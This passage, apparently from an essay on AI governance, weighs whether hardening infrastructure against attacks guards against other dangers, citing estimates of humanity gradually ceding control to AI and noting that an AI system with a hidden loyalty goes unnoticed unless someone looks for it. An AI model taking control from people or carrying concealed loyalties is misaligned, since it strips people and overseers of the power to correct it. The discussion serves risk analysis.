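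Hardening computers and borders does not protect shared resources on Earth either. A factory that poisons a river harms the town downstream even if nobody can hack the town's computers or invade it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Andrew Critch, who proposed the "AI immune system." He gave a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or a combination of these. Critch described automated industries that supply each other and no longer need people as workers or customers. His estimate is a personal judgment and much more pessimistic than Davidson's view.

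Hardening can also make bad outcomes permanent. A secure government that enslaves its people, or mistreats AIs that turn out to be able to suffer, would have no reason to fear outsiders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a lasting world government with no competing states, but a hundred well-defended governments could last just as long, and some might be terrible. The usual proposed remedies are agreements about growth, pollution and unclaimed resources. Countries would have to reach these agreements before any country had gained too much to be willing to sign.

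### Time for the other dangers

Supporters of hardening can answer that it doesn't have to solve every problem to be worth doing. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and all other dangers together have the same chance. The chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is then about 37 percent. If hardening removes the danger of attack, that chance rises to about 60 percent, which is a big improvement but still leaves about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

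Hardening could also reduce some of the other dangers indirectly. A government that isn't afraid of the next pandemic or blackout has less excuse to take emergency powers and less reason to rush to put AI in charge of its defenses. Officials would have more time to work on treaties and on rules about who may command AI. Davidson thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, because they will understand it much better by then and will have powerful AI to help.

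The extra time helps less against dangers that grow during it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens lose power to object with every year that AI replaces more workers and officials. People may also relax once the attacks stop, as many did once measles became rare. If an AI system already has a hidden loyalty, the extra time helps only if somebody is looking for it.

Nobody needs to delay filters in schools or repairs to hospital software, because they can't help a dictator much. AI police and armies could, so a country should settle who can give them orders, and who can refuse, before it makes them impossible to defeat.
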